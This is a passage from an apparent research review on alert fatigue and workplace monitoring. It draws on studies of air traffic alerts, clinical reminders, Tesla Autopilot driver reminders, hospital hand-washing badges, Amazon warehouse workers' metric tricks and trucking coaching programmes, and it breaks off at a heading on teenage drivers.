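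Air traffic controllers can also check alerts, and they are the best-known case of people living with false alerts without a cry-wolf effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined 495 alerts warning US controllers that aircraft were getting too close to each other. Overall, 45% were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58%. A conference paper on the project, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), reports 497 alerts from five facilities, 47% of them false.

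Air traffic controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered. But Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that the additional unanswered alerts were true, or that controllers at those centres responded more slowly. In many cases the controllers had changed an aircraft's course before the alert came. They complied less when a conflict was hard to visualise, and such conflicts are presumably also harder to check.

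This is strong evidence against the idea that false alerts always make people neglect alerts, but it comes from skilled controllers who could see the radar themselves. When controllers see a conflict before the software does, their response depends little on whether they trust the software. The alerts were also fairly accurate compared with many others. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in the centres that handle aircraft between airports were a nuisance, as were 91% of warnings that an aircraft was flying too low. A cry-wolf effect is more likely with the low-altitude warnings, which the 2009 study did not cover.

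### Do false alarms make people distrust silence?

Joachim Meyer, who introduced the distinction between compliance and reliance in alarm research, argued that compliance should depend on the PPV and reliance on the negative predictive value (NPV). The NPV is the share of silent moments that are harmless, which was 818 out of 820 in the earlier table of 1,000 moments. On this view, false alarms should make people respond less to alerts but give them no reason to doubt the system when it is silent.

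Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students, who used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge that was hard to read. There were 80 trials, 40 of which contained a fault. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 faults but also gave 32 false alarms. The fourth group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the faults.

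False alarms slowed the students' responses to true ones. Students whose alarm often went off falsely took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds with a perfect alarm and 0.91 seconds to notice the same faults with no alarm. They eventually agreed with 93% of true alarms, so the main change was that they checked the gauge before responding. They also followed the target less well while the alarm was silent, even though silence always meant that nothing was wrong. When the alarm missed faults, students relied less on its silence, but their response when it sounded did not change.

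However, the groups also heard different numbers of alarms: 72 for the group with false alarms, 40 for the group with the perfect alarm and 8 for the group whose alarm missed faults. Dixon and colleagues suggest that the interruptions themselves may have disturbed the students, and they propose an experiment that equalises the number of interruptions. They also suggest that a false alarm is more noticeable than a missed one and so damages trust in the whole system.

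*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) nearly avoids both difficulties. In the study, 60 students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images. They got feedback after each answer, so misses were as visible as false alarms. Two of the four blocks of images had no cues and served as a baseline. In the other two, a red or green cue came before every image, so everyone got the same number of cues. With the NPV fixed at 90%, students relied on the green cue when the PPV was 95% but not when it was 75%. Changing the NPV had no effect on compliance. This suggests that false alarms can damage reliance even when they bring no extra interruptions.

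Other experiments had different results. In the chemical plant, students trusted green lights more when the lights were right more often, and false alarms made no visible difference, although Manzey and colleagues had not designed the experiments to detect such an effect. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) found that student pilots complied less with a system that gave more false alerts but did better at a simultaneous steering task. That system also missed less, so the pilots had better reason not to check the traffic display.

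Drivers who rely less on the system may even be better off if they check their mirrors more. In a warehouse or clinic, workers who rely less on it have to monitor the task it was supposed to help with while also doing their other tasks.

### Does repetition wear people down by itself?

Laboratory sessions last an hour or two, which is too short to show the effects of a year of alerts. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City to test whether overload or habituation, which they called desensitization, better explained alert fatigue. The typical clinician received about 1,000 drug alerts a year and more than 4,000 reminders, such as a notice that a patient was due a vaccine.

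Clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit (rate ratio 0.70, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.82). It was a further 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year (0.90, 0.86 to 0.95). The number of patients a clinician saw in a year made no difference.

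The 30% figure is about what one would expect if clinicians had time for a fixed amount of extra work per visit, even if they were not paying less attention to reminders. By this estimate, a clinician who gets four reminders per visit accepts 70% as large a share of them as one who gets three, and so accepts 2.8 reminders (4 × 0.7) for every 3 the other accepts. If an employer tripled the number of corrections, workers might act on about as many as before, and the risk would then be that they choose the wrong ones.

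Ancker and colleagues treated repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts because there were more than a million alerts, too many to review by hand. Clinicians had an 87.9% chance of overriding repeats of a reminder they had overridden the first time, compared with 51.9% if they had accepted it. Someone who has already considered and declined a reminder learns little from seeing it again, so ignoring the repeat may be sensible rather than a sign of habituation. The study also compared different clinicians, and those who received many reminders had different patients from those who received few.

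To look for habituation directly, the researchers tracked how 46 clinicians responded to six new reminders. If the clinicians were getting used to them, acceptance should have started high and then declined. That happened with only one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, and the researchers think patients later in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose for about six months and then slowly declined, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern. Six reminders is a small sample, and the clinicians already received thousands a year, so they could have become habituated to reminders in general before these six appeared.

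The main evidence for habituation is a 2012 study by Embi and Leonard of alerts that asked doctors to refer patients to a clinical trial. Responses fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. There isn't enough information to attribute the decline to a sudden increase in other alerts, but it could still have a cause other than habituation. For example, doctors may have referred the obvious candidates first.

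Studies that count alerts without following individuals also conflict. Ancker and colleagues cite an influential review that found no relation across studies between the number of alerts and the share that doctors override. They also cite a trial in which Baseman and colleagues sent health workers public health messages by email, fax or text. With each additional message per week, the odds of remembering what a message said dropped by 41%. That is a large effect on memory, but it may not carry over to whether people act on the messages.

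### More frequent feedback, all of it accurate

Experiments on performance feedback come closest to varying only how often people receive feedback, because the feedback is accurate at any frequency. They mostly give people scores and results rather than instructions to do something differently, but scores are a large part of what systems such as Drivosity's deliver.

Lurie and Swaminathan (2009), in *Is timely information always better?*, studied the newsvendor problem, in which a seller decides how much stock to order before knowing demand. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Downside of Real-Time Data*, undergraduates who received more frequent reports made worse decisions, especially when the figures varied a lot at random. Lurie and Swaminathan attribute this to focusing too much on the most recent data and failing to compare several periods.

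*The impact of feedback frequency on learning and task performance* (Lam, DeRue and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which more frequent feedback helped at first and then hurt. SmartBrief's *How much feedback is too much?* describes a 70-minute defence simulation in which participants received feedback two, four, seven or 14 times (from every 35 minutes to every five). At high frequencies, people put in less effort and performed worse. The pattern also depended on how much pleasant emotion people felt (positive affect). The drop in effort could come from habituation, but SmartBrief's explanation is closer to overload, since people have to take in each piece of feedback and deal with how it makes them feel.

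*The performance effect of feedback frequency and detail* (Casas-Arce, Lourenço and Martínez-Jerez, 2016) reports the largest of these experiments, run at Multiasistencia, a Spanish company that arranges home repairs for insurers. The researchers randomly assigned 800 plumbers, painters and other tradespeople to receive customer satisfaction scores weekly or monthly, either as an average or job by job. The tradespeople could earn a bonus for meeting a target and did not know about the experiment. Those who received monthly scores for each job did best. Neither weekly group did better than the comparison group, which got a monthly average.

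Casas-Arce and colleagues conclude that people gave too much weight to the latest report. Weekly reports could also lower effort if workers who saw a bad score in the third week reasonably gave up on that month's bonus. To rule this out, the researchers looked at the first week of the month, when everyone starts again. The weekly groups were already behind in that week, particularly after a bad report at the end of the previous month.

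Accuracy is not quite constant in this experiment, though it appears to be. A weekly average covers about a quarter as many jobs as a monthly one, so its chance variation is about twice as large (the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of scores). Each weekly report was true about that week but was a poorer guide than a monthly one to how good the worker was. People could have recovered the monthly figure by averaging four weekly reports, but apparently they didn't.

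The weekly groups therefore struggled because they took the feedback seriously and read too much into it, not because of distrust, habituation or overload. A daily friendliness score has the same problem, but a warning about speeding does not, since one instance is enough to show that the driver was speeding. Casas-Arce and colleagues also found no difference between the groups in tasks where the workers could see the result for themselves, such as finishing a repair on time.

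Feedback does usually improve performance. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, Kluger and DeNisi's 1996 meta-analysis of 607 effects, found an average improvement of 0.41 standard deviations, although more than a third of the interventions made performance worse. Casas-Arce and colleagues note that most studies of frequency favour more frequent feedback, but that many of those studies added detail or training at the same time.

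### What intensive-care nurses report

Intensive-care nurses hear more alarms than almost any other workers. *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, a 2025 interview study, reports that one study found an average of 152.5 alarms per bed per day, or about one every nine and a half minutes. *Associations of alarm fatigue with occupational burnout and sleep quality* (2026) cites estimates that 85% to 99% of alarms in these units are false or clinically unimportant.

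Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues reviewed 13 articles in *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026). In one article, 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. In another, 81.3% said alarms added to their workload. The review also links high workload to slower responses and describes nurses who switch alarms off or walk past them.

Most of these findings come from questionnaires. A nurse may correctly report ignoring alarms, but the answer doesn't show whether the cause was the number of alarms, the false ones or a heavy workload, because intensive-care nurses face all three at once. Bråberg and colleagues did not assess the quality of the studies they included. It is also unclear whether alarm fatigue leads to burnout. *Correlates of burnout among Chinese ICU nurses*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.55 between the two,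 but nurses who are already exhausted may find the same alarms harder to bear.

*Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025) surveyed 70 nurses at a German university hospital and found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. If exposure alone caused alarm fatigue, the nurses who worked more days should have reported more of it. However, the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect, and days per month is a rough measure of how many alarms a nurse hears.

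Interviews suggest that distrust can even occur without fatigue. A participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said that the hospital's alerts were so ineffective that staff did not rely on them, "so there's no fatigue involved there". Someone who completely distrusts a system no longer has to work out which alerts to believe.

### Which explanation fits, and what nobody has tried

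| Evidence | What varied | Result | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bliss | Accuracy | Most people answered about the share of alarms that were true | Distrust |
| Manzey and colleagues, no checking | Accuracy, with fewer alarms where accuracy was low | Many ignored alarms when half or fewer were true | Distrust |
| Manzey and colleagues, extra task | Workload and accuracy | Less checking, more reliance on prior belief | Overload combined with distrust |
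| Wickens and colleagues, air traffic | Share of false alerts | No neglect of true alerts | None, and evidence against distrust where people can check |
| Ancker and colleagues, reminders per visit | Number of reminders, accuracy unknown | 30% lower acceptance per extra reminder | Overload |
| Ancker and colleagues, new reminders | Time since introduction | No general decline | None, and weak evidence against habituation |
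| Embi and Leonard | Time since introduction | Fall from about 50% to 35% | Habituation |
| Lam and colleagues | Frequency of feedback | Worse performance at high frequency | Overload or habituation |
| Casas-Arce and colleagues | Frequency of feedback | Weekly reports no better than a monthly average | None of the three; people overreacted to recent scores |

Distrust has the best experimental support. Overload also has a good deal, but habituation has surprisingly little given how often people cite it. This may be partly because habituation takes longer to appear than most experiments last.

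No published trial of an AI supervisor has varied the number of corrections while keeping their accuracy the same. Such a trial would not be technically difficult. Penda's shadow mode already generated alerts without showing them, and a similar system could withhold a random half of its corrections from some workers. This would remove right and wrong corrections in equal proportion, halving the frequency without changing the PPV. Withholding safety warnings would be hard to justify, but an employer could withhold minor advice, such as advice about the order of steps in a task.

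Such a trial would also need to compare quiet and busy shifts, since the frequency of corrections should matter much more on busy ones if overload is the cause. To separate habituation from overload, the system could give some workers identical wording every time and others a freshly worded message with the same content and length, which a language model can easily write. New wording should restore some of the response if people have tired of the repeated message, but it wouldn't help workers who are short of time.

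## Over weeks of correction, do people learn the behaviour or learn the system?

People who receive corrections for weeks learn how the system works. They find out how long it waits before it issues an alert, what its sensor misses and which response silences it. They can use this knowledge to do what the correction is for, or to avoid alerts without doing it, which is gaming. The record of alerts may look the same either way, so researchers need another way to see what people did, such as the in-car video used in a field study of Tesla drivers.

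### A month with Autopilot's reminders

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car within its lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) analysed a month of driving by 14 people who had never used such a system. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US non-profit, paid for the analysis. MIT researchers had given each driver about an hour and a half of training and a 2020 Model 3 to use as their own car. Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers received 3,858 reminders to pay attention, about one every three miles.

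The car judged attention from the steering wheel. Its sensor registered turning force, so a hand that rested on the wheel without moving it could go undetected. If the sensor detected nothing for a while, the car went through up to four stages:

1. A small icon of grey hands appeared on the central screen with a flashing blue light and an instruction to apply a slight turning force to the wheel. There was no sound.
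2. The hands turned red, the light flashed faster and a short tone sounded.
3. Two short tones sounded.
4. A continuous tone sounded, the car slowed down, and Autopilot's steering became unavailable for the rest of the drive (a lockout).

The first stage lasted up to 15 seconds, and the car sometimes skipped a stage. Drivers could end the sequence by nudging the steering wheel, turning a scroll wheel on it or pressing a stalk. All of this describes Tesla's software in 2021 and 2022. The cars had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot did not yet use it to monitor attention.

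### What an alert log would have shown

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 | Would an alert log contain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 | Yes |
| Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 | Yes |
| Average length of a first-stage reminder | 3.45 seconds | 3.08 seconds | Yes |
| Reminders that began with a hand already on the wheel | 80% | 43% | No |
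| Time for a driver with both hands off to put one back | 2.77 seconds | 2.81 seconds | No |

Someone with only the log would probably call the reminders a success. Drivers ended 98% of them at the first stage. By week 4 the rate of escalated reminders had fallen by 64%, and lockouts had almost stopped. First-stage reminders were also shorter, which suggests that drivers were answering faster. The only figure that doesn't fit is the 26% rise in the rate of first-stage reminders, which a manager could easily blame on an oversensitive sensor.

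The video showed a different pattern. Mueller and colleagues had people code what drivers did from ten seconds before each reminder until ten seconds after it. Around first-stage reminders, the share of time with both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1. The share of time spent on phones, food and other activities unrelated to driving rose by nine points. Once a reminder ended, drivers took their hands off again about a second sooner than they had at first.

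Drivers also spent more of their time looking down or over their shoulders, a rise of nine percentage points. But the share of time they spent glancing at the central screen fell by eight points, so the time they spent looking at the road can't have changed much. New owners probably look at the screen a lot while they learn the car, and some of that time later went to other things. The evidence that drivers paid less attention therefore comes more from what they did with their hands and their other activities than from where they looked.

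From week 1 to week 4, the log would have shown a 26% rise in reminders, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while the number of hands-off stretches long enough to trigger a reminder more than tripled. Drivers with both hands off the wheel received about 20% of the reminders in week 1, or 52 per 1,000 miles, and 57% in week 4, or 189. These figures are approximate, because the video did not show the drivers' hands in almost a fifth of cases and some drivers received far more reminders than others.

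If a reminder counts as right when both hands are off the wheel, the reminders' PPV rose from 20% to 57% over the month. As in the earlier worked example, PPV rose because the behaviour became more common, not because the sensor improved. An operator who judged the system by its PPV would again have seen this as progress.

### Did the drivers game the system?

The on-screen instruction was to apply a slight turning force to the wheel, and drivers ended the reminder this way in about two-thirds of cases. In 126 cases they used a knee or another part of the body. They followed the wording almost perfectly. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the institute's president, David Harkey, said that people who learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds will do exactly that.

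Many drivers had a good reason to learn to nudge the wheel. Over the month, 52% of first-stage reminders came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. Drivers also had at least one hand on the wheel at the start of eight of the nine lockout sequences in which the video showed their hands. When the sensor misses a driver's hand, nudging the wheel is the only sensible response. But a driver who has let go can use the same nudge to keep their hands off for longer. Wrong reminders in the first week may have taught drivers to do this by the fourth week.

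This may also explain why reminders ended sooner even though drivers with both hands off the wheel took as long as before to put one back. The half-second reduction probably came from drivers who already had a hand on the wheel and had learned that they needed to move it.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned the timing of the sequence and used the gaps for other activities. They had fewer long lapses and more short ones. That could be an improvement, since longer lapses carry a higher crash risk, but IIHS points out that short lapses can become so frequent that the attention between them has little value. The study did not measure crashes or near misses, so it is unclear which effect was larger. The first-stage reminder also had a small drawback, because drivers had to look at the screen. They looked at the road 77% of the time before the reminder and 56% during it.

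The study had only fourteen drivers, and one of them accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the fall in lockouts largely reflects that driver's behaviour. The drivers were getting used to a new car as well as to Autopilot, and a month may have been too short for their behaviour to settle.

### Would drivers have drifted anyway?

The Tesla study had no group that drove without reminders. Drivers might have let go of the wheel more as they came to trust the steering, regardless of the reminders. The reminders may even have prevented a larger change.

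*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), a companion study of Volvo's Pilot Assist, a similar system, helps only a little. It followed 29 people who each drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. Volvo updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. The table gives the share of time drivers spent on things like eating, grooming or using a phone while Pilot Assist was on.

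| Group | Weeks 1–2 | Weeks 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist on in weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before both updates | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| After an update to the steering | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| After a second update, which added escalating warnings | 31.8% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

In the first two groups distraction more than tripled, which fits the idea that people drift as they grow comfortable. But those groups used Pilot Assist for an hour or less in the second half, so a single long distraction, such as eating a meal, could have changed the figure a lot. The third group had by far the most data and was distracted about a third of the time from the start, even though it had the firmest warnings. The researchers had recruited this group for heavier motorway driving, and its training had emphasised the benefits of the system, so the result does not show that the warnings backfired.

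Drivers in the second group kept a hand on the wheel almost all the time they used Pilot Assist, yet they spent a quarter of the later period on other things. They didn't need to trick the sensor, because they were doing what it measured, but a hand on the wheel is weak evidence of attention.

### What cameras have changed

Tesla has since changed how it monitors drivers. *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles in 2023 to make sure drivers paid attention. According to *Tesla driver caught asleep at 100 km/h* (Lambert, 2026), a cabin camera has been the main monitor since the 2024 release of version 12.4 of Full Self-Driving, software that does more of the driving than Autopilot but still requires an attentive driver. A camera that tracks the face and eyes can catch someone who nudges the wheel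 while reading a phone. But Tesla's manual says the camera check doesn't work in poor light or when sunglasses hide the eyes, so drivers can discover new gaps in the monitoring.

Claims Journal also reports that NBC News counted 43 videos that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. The videos suggest that the monitoring still fails with some drivers, but they don't show how often.

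Nobody appears to have repeated the Autopilot study with camera monitoring. The closest study is *Operational Evaluation of a Pre-Production L2 System HMI* (2025), in which 27 drivers covered 354,768 miles over 14 months with a system that monitored them and escalated its alerts. They were highly responsive to its attention reminders, but so were the Tesla drivers. *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (Cox, Teoh and Cicchino, 2025) surveyed 3,475 owners of Subarus with a camera monitor and found that 87% said they kept it on for most or all drives. Most owners evidently tolerate the camera, but we can't tell from this figure whether it makes them more attentive.

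### Three years of hand-washing records

*Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017) covers three and a half years of hand-hygiene monitoring in 71 hospital units. More than 5,200 caregivers wore radio badges that recorded when they entered a patient's room and whether they used the hand-hygiene dispenser there. Managers received each caregiver's rate and could pass it on or act on it, so any correction usually came later and from a person.

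Hand-washing compliance rose from about 40% before the badges to about 55%, according to RFID Journal's *Researchers Say RFID-Related Process Improvements Require Managerial Commitment* (2016). Units started at different times, which let the researchers separate the effect of the badges from general trends. Compliance did not change among workers without badges, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing*. Units that started with lower compliance, and so most needed to improve, gained less.

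The improvement continued for about 20 months, so a one-year trial would have missed the slow reversal that followed. After three years, dispenser use had fallen back to its level in the first month of monitoring, still well above the level before monitoring began. The researchers calculated that at this pace the whole gain would take ten years to disappear.

Twelve units at nine hospitals stopped using the badges, typically after a year, when their budgets ran out. Some kept counting dispenser use, so the researchers could measure compliance after monitoring ended. It was about 44%, compared with about 46% before monitoring began. That difference is small, but staff had not kept the habit after a year of washing their hands more often.

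One explanation is what psychologists call crowding out: monitoring had replaced the caregivers' own reasons for washing their hands with fear of a penalty, so they had no reason to continue once the penalty was gone. Hengchen Dai, one of the researchers, says in WashU's *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance* that they lacked the data to test this explanation. Staff could also have taken the end of monitoring as a sign that management no longer cared. Hospitals that let the funding lapse may have been less committed in other ways too, and the researchers had no information about how managers used the monitoring data.

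These caregivers probably weren't gaming the system on a large scale, though a badge can't detect whether someone rubbed the gel in. They seem to have done what the hospital wanted while it was monitoring them and to have stopped when it wasn't.

### The tricks of Amazon's warehouses

The records of drivers and caregivers show what they did, but not why. For *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), Cheon and Erickson asked Amazon warehouse workers directly, interviewing 16 people from 16 warehouses in the United States. They also followed three online communities of workers over two years.

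The workers' scanners time the gap between scans and convert it to an hourly rate, which many workers see on a screen all day. Workers said online that new pickers, who fetch items from shelves, had to pick more than 200 items an hour, and 420 in busy seasons. If a scanner records nothing for a few minutes, the system logs "time off task" and the worker may have to explain it to a manager. Managers can discipline or dismiss workers over either their rate or their time off task.

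The workers described many ways to improve their numbers, which they called tricks:

- A worker with ten copies of the same book scans one copy and the shelf ten times in a row, then puts all ten away at once, so the system records ten very fast placements.
- A picker who gets a widely spread route logs out for five minutes so that the system gives it to someone else.
- A picker with a printer on their cart prints the barcodes of items and shelves and scans them without walking to each one.
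- A worker who needs a break asks a friend at the next station to scan an item for them, which keeps the clock from running.

Some of these tricks do more harm than others. Scanning the books in a batch does little harm because they all reach the shelf, though a miscount would make the inventory wrong. Batch scanning resembles the first of the two stops that some Amazon drivers make for the camera. Logging out of a bad route improves one worker's rate by giving a colleague the slow work. Scanning printed barcodes could defeat a check that the worker is at the right shelf. A company that only counted tricks would treat them all as the same offence.

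Cheon and Erickson distinguish resistance that contains active or passive consent from resistance that contains none, and they see the tricks as the first kind. They draw on the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who found while working in a factory that he and his colleagues had turned beating their quota into a game. The game made the day bearable and also made them work harder for the company. Warehouse workers who fake a faster rate likewise accept that the rate is what matters, and most of their tricks serve the company's aim of high output.

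Some workers also had reason to think the numbers were unfair. Scanners logged them out without warning, and a stopped conveyor belt could hurt their rate. One worker said that breaks counted against the rate, so people sped up afterwards to make up the time. Tricks can therefore correct errors that count against workers as well as hide slow work. Similarly, Tesla drivers nudged the wheel when the sensor had missed a hand that was already on it.

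Secrecy did not stop workers from learning the tricks. Some started without knowing how the system tracked them and found out from colleagues, managers or online. However, the interviews can't show how common the tricks are, because the researchers did not go into the warehouses and people who discuss work in online forums probably know more tricks than most.

### How to tell learning from gaming

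An employer or researcher cannot tell from the system's log alone whether people have learned the behaviour or the system, because the log records the measure that people learn to satisfy. They need at least one other measure, and preferably also a period with the system switched off. The table shows what each kind of learning would look like.

| What people learned | The system's own measure | A separate measure that carries no penalty | After the system stops |
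|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour | Improves | Improves | Stays improved |
| To behave while monitored | Improves | Improves | Returns to the old level or below |
| To satisfy the sensor | Improves | Flat or worse | Little change |

The hand-washing units fit the second row best. The Tesla drivers partly fit the third, but their long lapses really did become rarer. Penda's clinicians could fit any of the rows, because the fall in AI Consult's first-pass red alerts might mean better care or notes the tool was more likely to approve.

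In the Tesla study, the separate measure was the video. Such a measure has to capture the same behaviour without giving people a reason to satisfy it, which is difficult because they may notice it and change. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports that human observers in a São Paulo intensive-care unit recorded 56% compliance in one phase and 65% in another, while sensors found 40% when no observer was there. Researchers call a change in behaviour under observation the Hawthorne effect. Part of the gap could have another cause, since the sensors ran around the clock and observers may have seen busier or quieter hours. Vaisman, Bannerman and Matelski (2020), in *Out of sight, out of mind*, found that the effect of human auditors on hand hygiene did not last long, so occasional audits would overstate how well staff normally comply.

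A designer could test which of the two drivers have learned by randomly varying the time before the first reminder, so that nobody could learn it. Drivers who had learned to pay attention would behave much as before, while those who had learned the timer would get caught more often at first. They would then either keep their hands on the wheel or nudge it more often to be safe, and video would still be needed to tell which. Similarly, changing how a warehouse system times scans would show which workers depended on the old method.

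Outcomes such as crashes, infections and stock errors are harder to game than a sensor, but a small study usually records too few of them to show an effect. In a study with 14 drivers and 12,161 miles, a researcher would expect almost no crashes whether or not the reminders worked. A fleet with thousands of vans could use crash data if it introduced the system in some depots before others, as the hospitals did with their badges.

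Switching the system off shows whether the change lasts, but a relapse does not prove that people were gaming the system. The caregivers really did use the dispensers more while they wore badges. The test also requires a measure that continues after the system is off. The researchers could learn what happened after monitoring ended only because some hospitals kept counting dispenser use. A van company that removed its cameras would usually lose its only record of how people drove, so it would need to install another sensor beforehand to find out whether they had learned anything.

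## Do corrections work without a person behind them?

Tesla's reminders went only to the driver, while hospital managers could look up each caregiver's hand-washing rate and discuss it with them. In most workplace systems, software sends the alert and a manager may follow up. To measure the effect of the alerts alone, researchers have to compare people who get only alerts with people who also hear from someone about their alerts.

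### Warning lights, with and without a coach

Bell, Taylor and colleagues (2016) made this comparison in *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors*. They studied 625 commercial drivers in the United States, who drove either refrigerated trucks to convenience stores or pickups to oil and gas sites. The researchers collected data from 315 vehicles at 20 sites between April 2012 and July 2014.

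A box near the rear-view mirror showed a green light and flashed yellow or red after a harsh manoeuvre such as hard braking or swerving. It made no sound, and supervisors got no report of the flashes, so nobody followed them up. During the coaching periods the lights kept working, and supervisors could also watch video from cameras facing the driver and the road. They were supposed to meet weekly with each driver who had a serious clip, watch it together in private and talk about safer habits. Their training recommended a positive tone, like a sports coach reviewing a match.

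All the vehicles began with a baseline period without lights or coaching. One group of sites then got lights alone, followed by coaching with lights. Another got the same treatments in reverse order, and a control group got neither. The study ended with all sites under baseline conditions again. The cameras recorded throughout, and every site, including the control sites, saw a weekly chart of its drivers' overall record.

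To measure the results, the researchers sampled one clip per vehicle per day from those triggered by hard braking and similar movements. Observers at the camera supplier checked each clip for about 60 risky behaviours and scored it from 0 to 4. The table shows the share of clips that scored 3 or 4.

| Period | Drivers with feedback | Control drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.5% | 12.6% |
| Lights alone, before any coaching | 7.5% | 9.8% |
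| Coaching with lights | 6.0% | 9.8% |
| Lights alone, after coaching | 6.7% | 9.8% |
| All feedback withdrawn | 4.8% | 10.6% |

Control drivers improved by 9.8% over the two middle periods combined, without any personal feedback. Only improvement beyond that among the treated drivers can be attributed to the lights or the coaching.

Lights alone did not clearly reduce risky clips compared with no feedback. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.86 (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 1.43), where 1 means the odds of a risky clip changed equally in both groups. The interval is wide enough to allow for a worthwhile benefit or none. Coaching with lights did better than no feedback (0.52, 0.33 to 0.82) and better than lights alone (0.61, 0.43 to 0.86).

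The raw counts suggest a smaller benefit than the model's ratio of 0.52. The odds of a risky clip fell by about 46% with coaching and by about 24% among control drivers, which gives a ratio of about 0.72. The model compares each group with its own baseline, so the two ratios need not match, but I would not say coaching halved the risk.

After the lights and the coaching stopped, the drivers who had received them still did much better than the control group (0.27, 0.12 to 0.60). Hand-washing fell back when hospitals stopped using their badges, but the trucks' cameras kept recording, and the drivers presumably knew it.

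Seat belts were the most common problem, and the researchers analysed them separately. Drivers were unbelted in 21.3% of clips at baseline, 14.2% with coaching and 14.9% after all feedback ended. Control drivers went from 31.2% to 40.1% and then to 25.3%. Coaching looked very effective compared with the control group while it lasted (0.18), partly because control drivers were getting worse. By the end the difference was no longer significant, but the coached drivers had hardly slipped, while the control drivers had improved.

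### What the coach brought besides being human

Besides not coming from a person, the lights responded only to how the vehicle moved, so they could not prompt a driver to put down a phone or fasten a belt. Yet unsafe stopping made up 36% of the behaviours in the serious clips, missing seat belts about 20%, distractions such as eating and smoking 14%, and hand-held phones 13.5%. The measure also ignored how many clips a driver triggered in a day. A driver who went from braking hard ten times a day to twice would have shown no improvement unless the sampled clip also looked safer. Bell and colleagues accept that lights might do better if researchers counted only manoeuvres.

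The coach was probably also right more often than the lights. In 55% of the usable clips the observers saw no risky behaviour, although a harsh movement had set off the camera. The researchers had made this trigger unusually sensitive, and the lights may have been more selective. But a light that reacts to hard braking will sometimes flash at a driver who has just avoided a collision, while supervisors chose clips that someone had already checked. Coaching was also rarer, with at most a few clips a week. The earlier findings on accuracy and frequency could therefore explain the result as well as a preference for people could.

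A supervisor can also reward a driver or make the driver's life difficult, but the researchers did not know whether supervisors at the two companies did either, and they had no record of what supervisors and drivers discussed. Human supervisors can neglect to give corrections, too. They logged at least one session with 258 of the 292 drivers who needed coaching (88%), but at one site they reached only 52%.

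No group got coaching without lights, so the lights may have added nothing to the result of lights and coaching combined. The researchers randomly assigned the oil and gas sites to groups, but not the trucking sites. The camera company, which had an interest in the outcome, scored the clips.

Newer work by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute suggests that coaching has more effect when it comes within a week of the event. Truck Drivers US's *How Effective Are In-Cab Monitoring and Coaching Systems?* summarises a talk on this work by Susan Soccolich, a researcher at the institute, covering seven fleets, 354 drivers and 3.8 million miles of driving. A plausible explanation is that drivers can still remember the event and the reasons for it, but fleets that coach promptly may also be better run in general.

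The article gives results for two of the fleets. Serious events fell by 64% in one and 37% in the other during the nine-month trial, and the reductions were 73% and 69% in the two months after the systems were removed. The larger reductions after removal could reflect lasting learning, or a trend that had little to do with the systems. The article describes no control group, and in Bell and colleagues' study the share of risky clips fell by about a fifth among drivers who got no personal feedback.

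In *Effects of Behavior-Based Driver Feedback Systems on Commercial Long Haul Operator Safety*, Pradhan, Lin and colleagues (2017) used one trucking fleet's introduction of such a system as a natural experiment. Drivers who got feedback from safety managers improved significantly more than drivers who got none. This supports coaching, but it does not separate the effect of the coach from the effect of the monitoring.

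### Teenagers, alerts and parents

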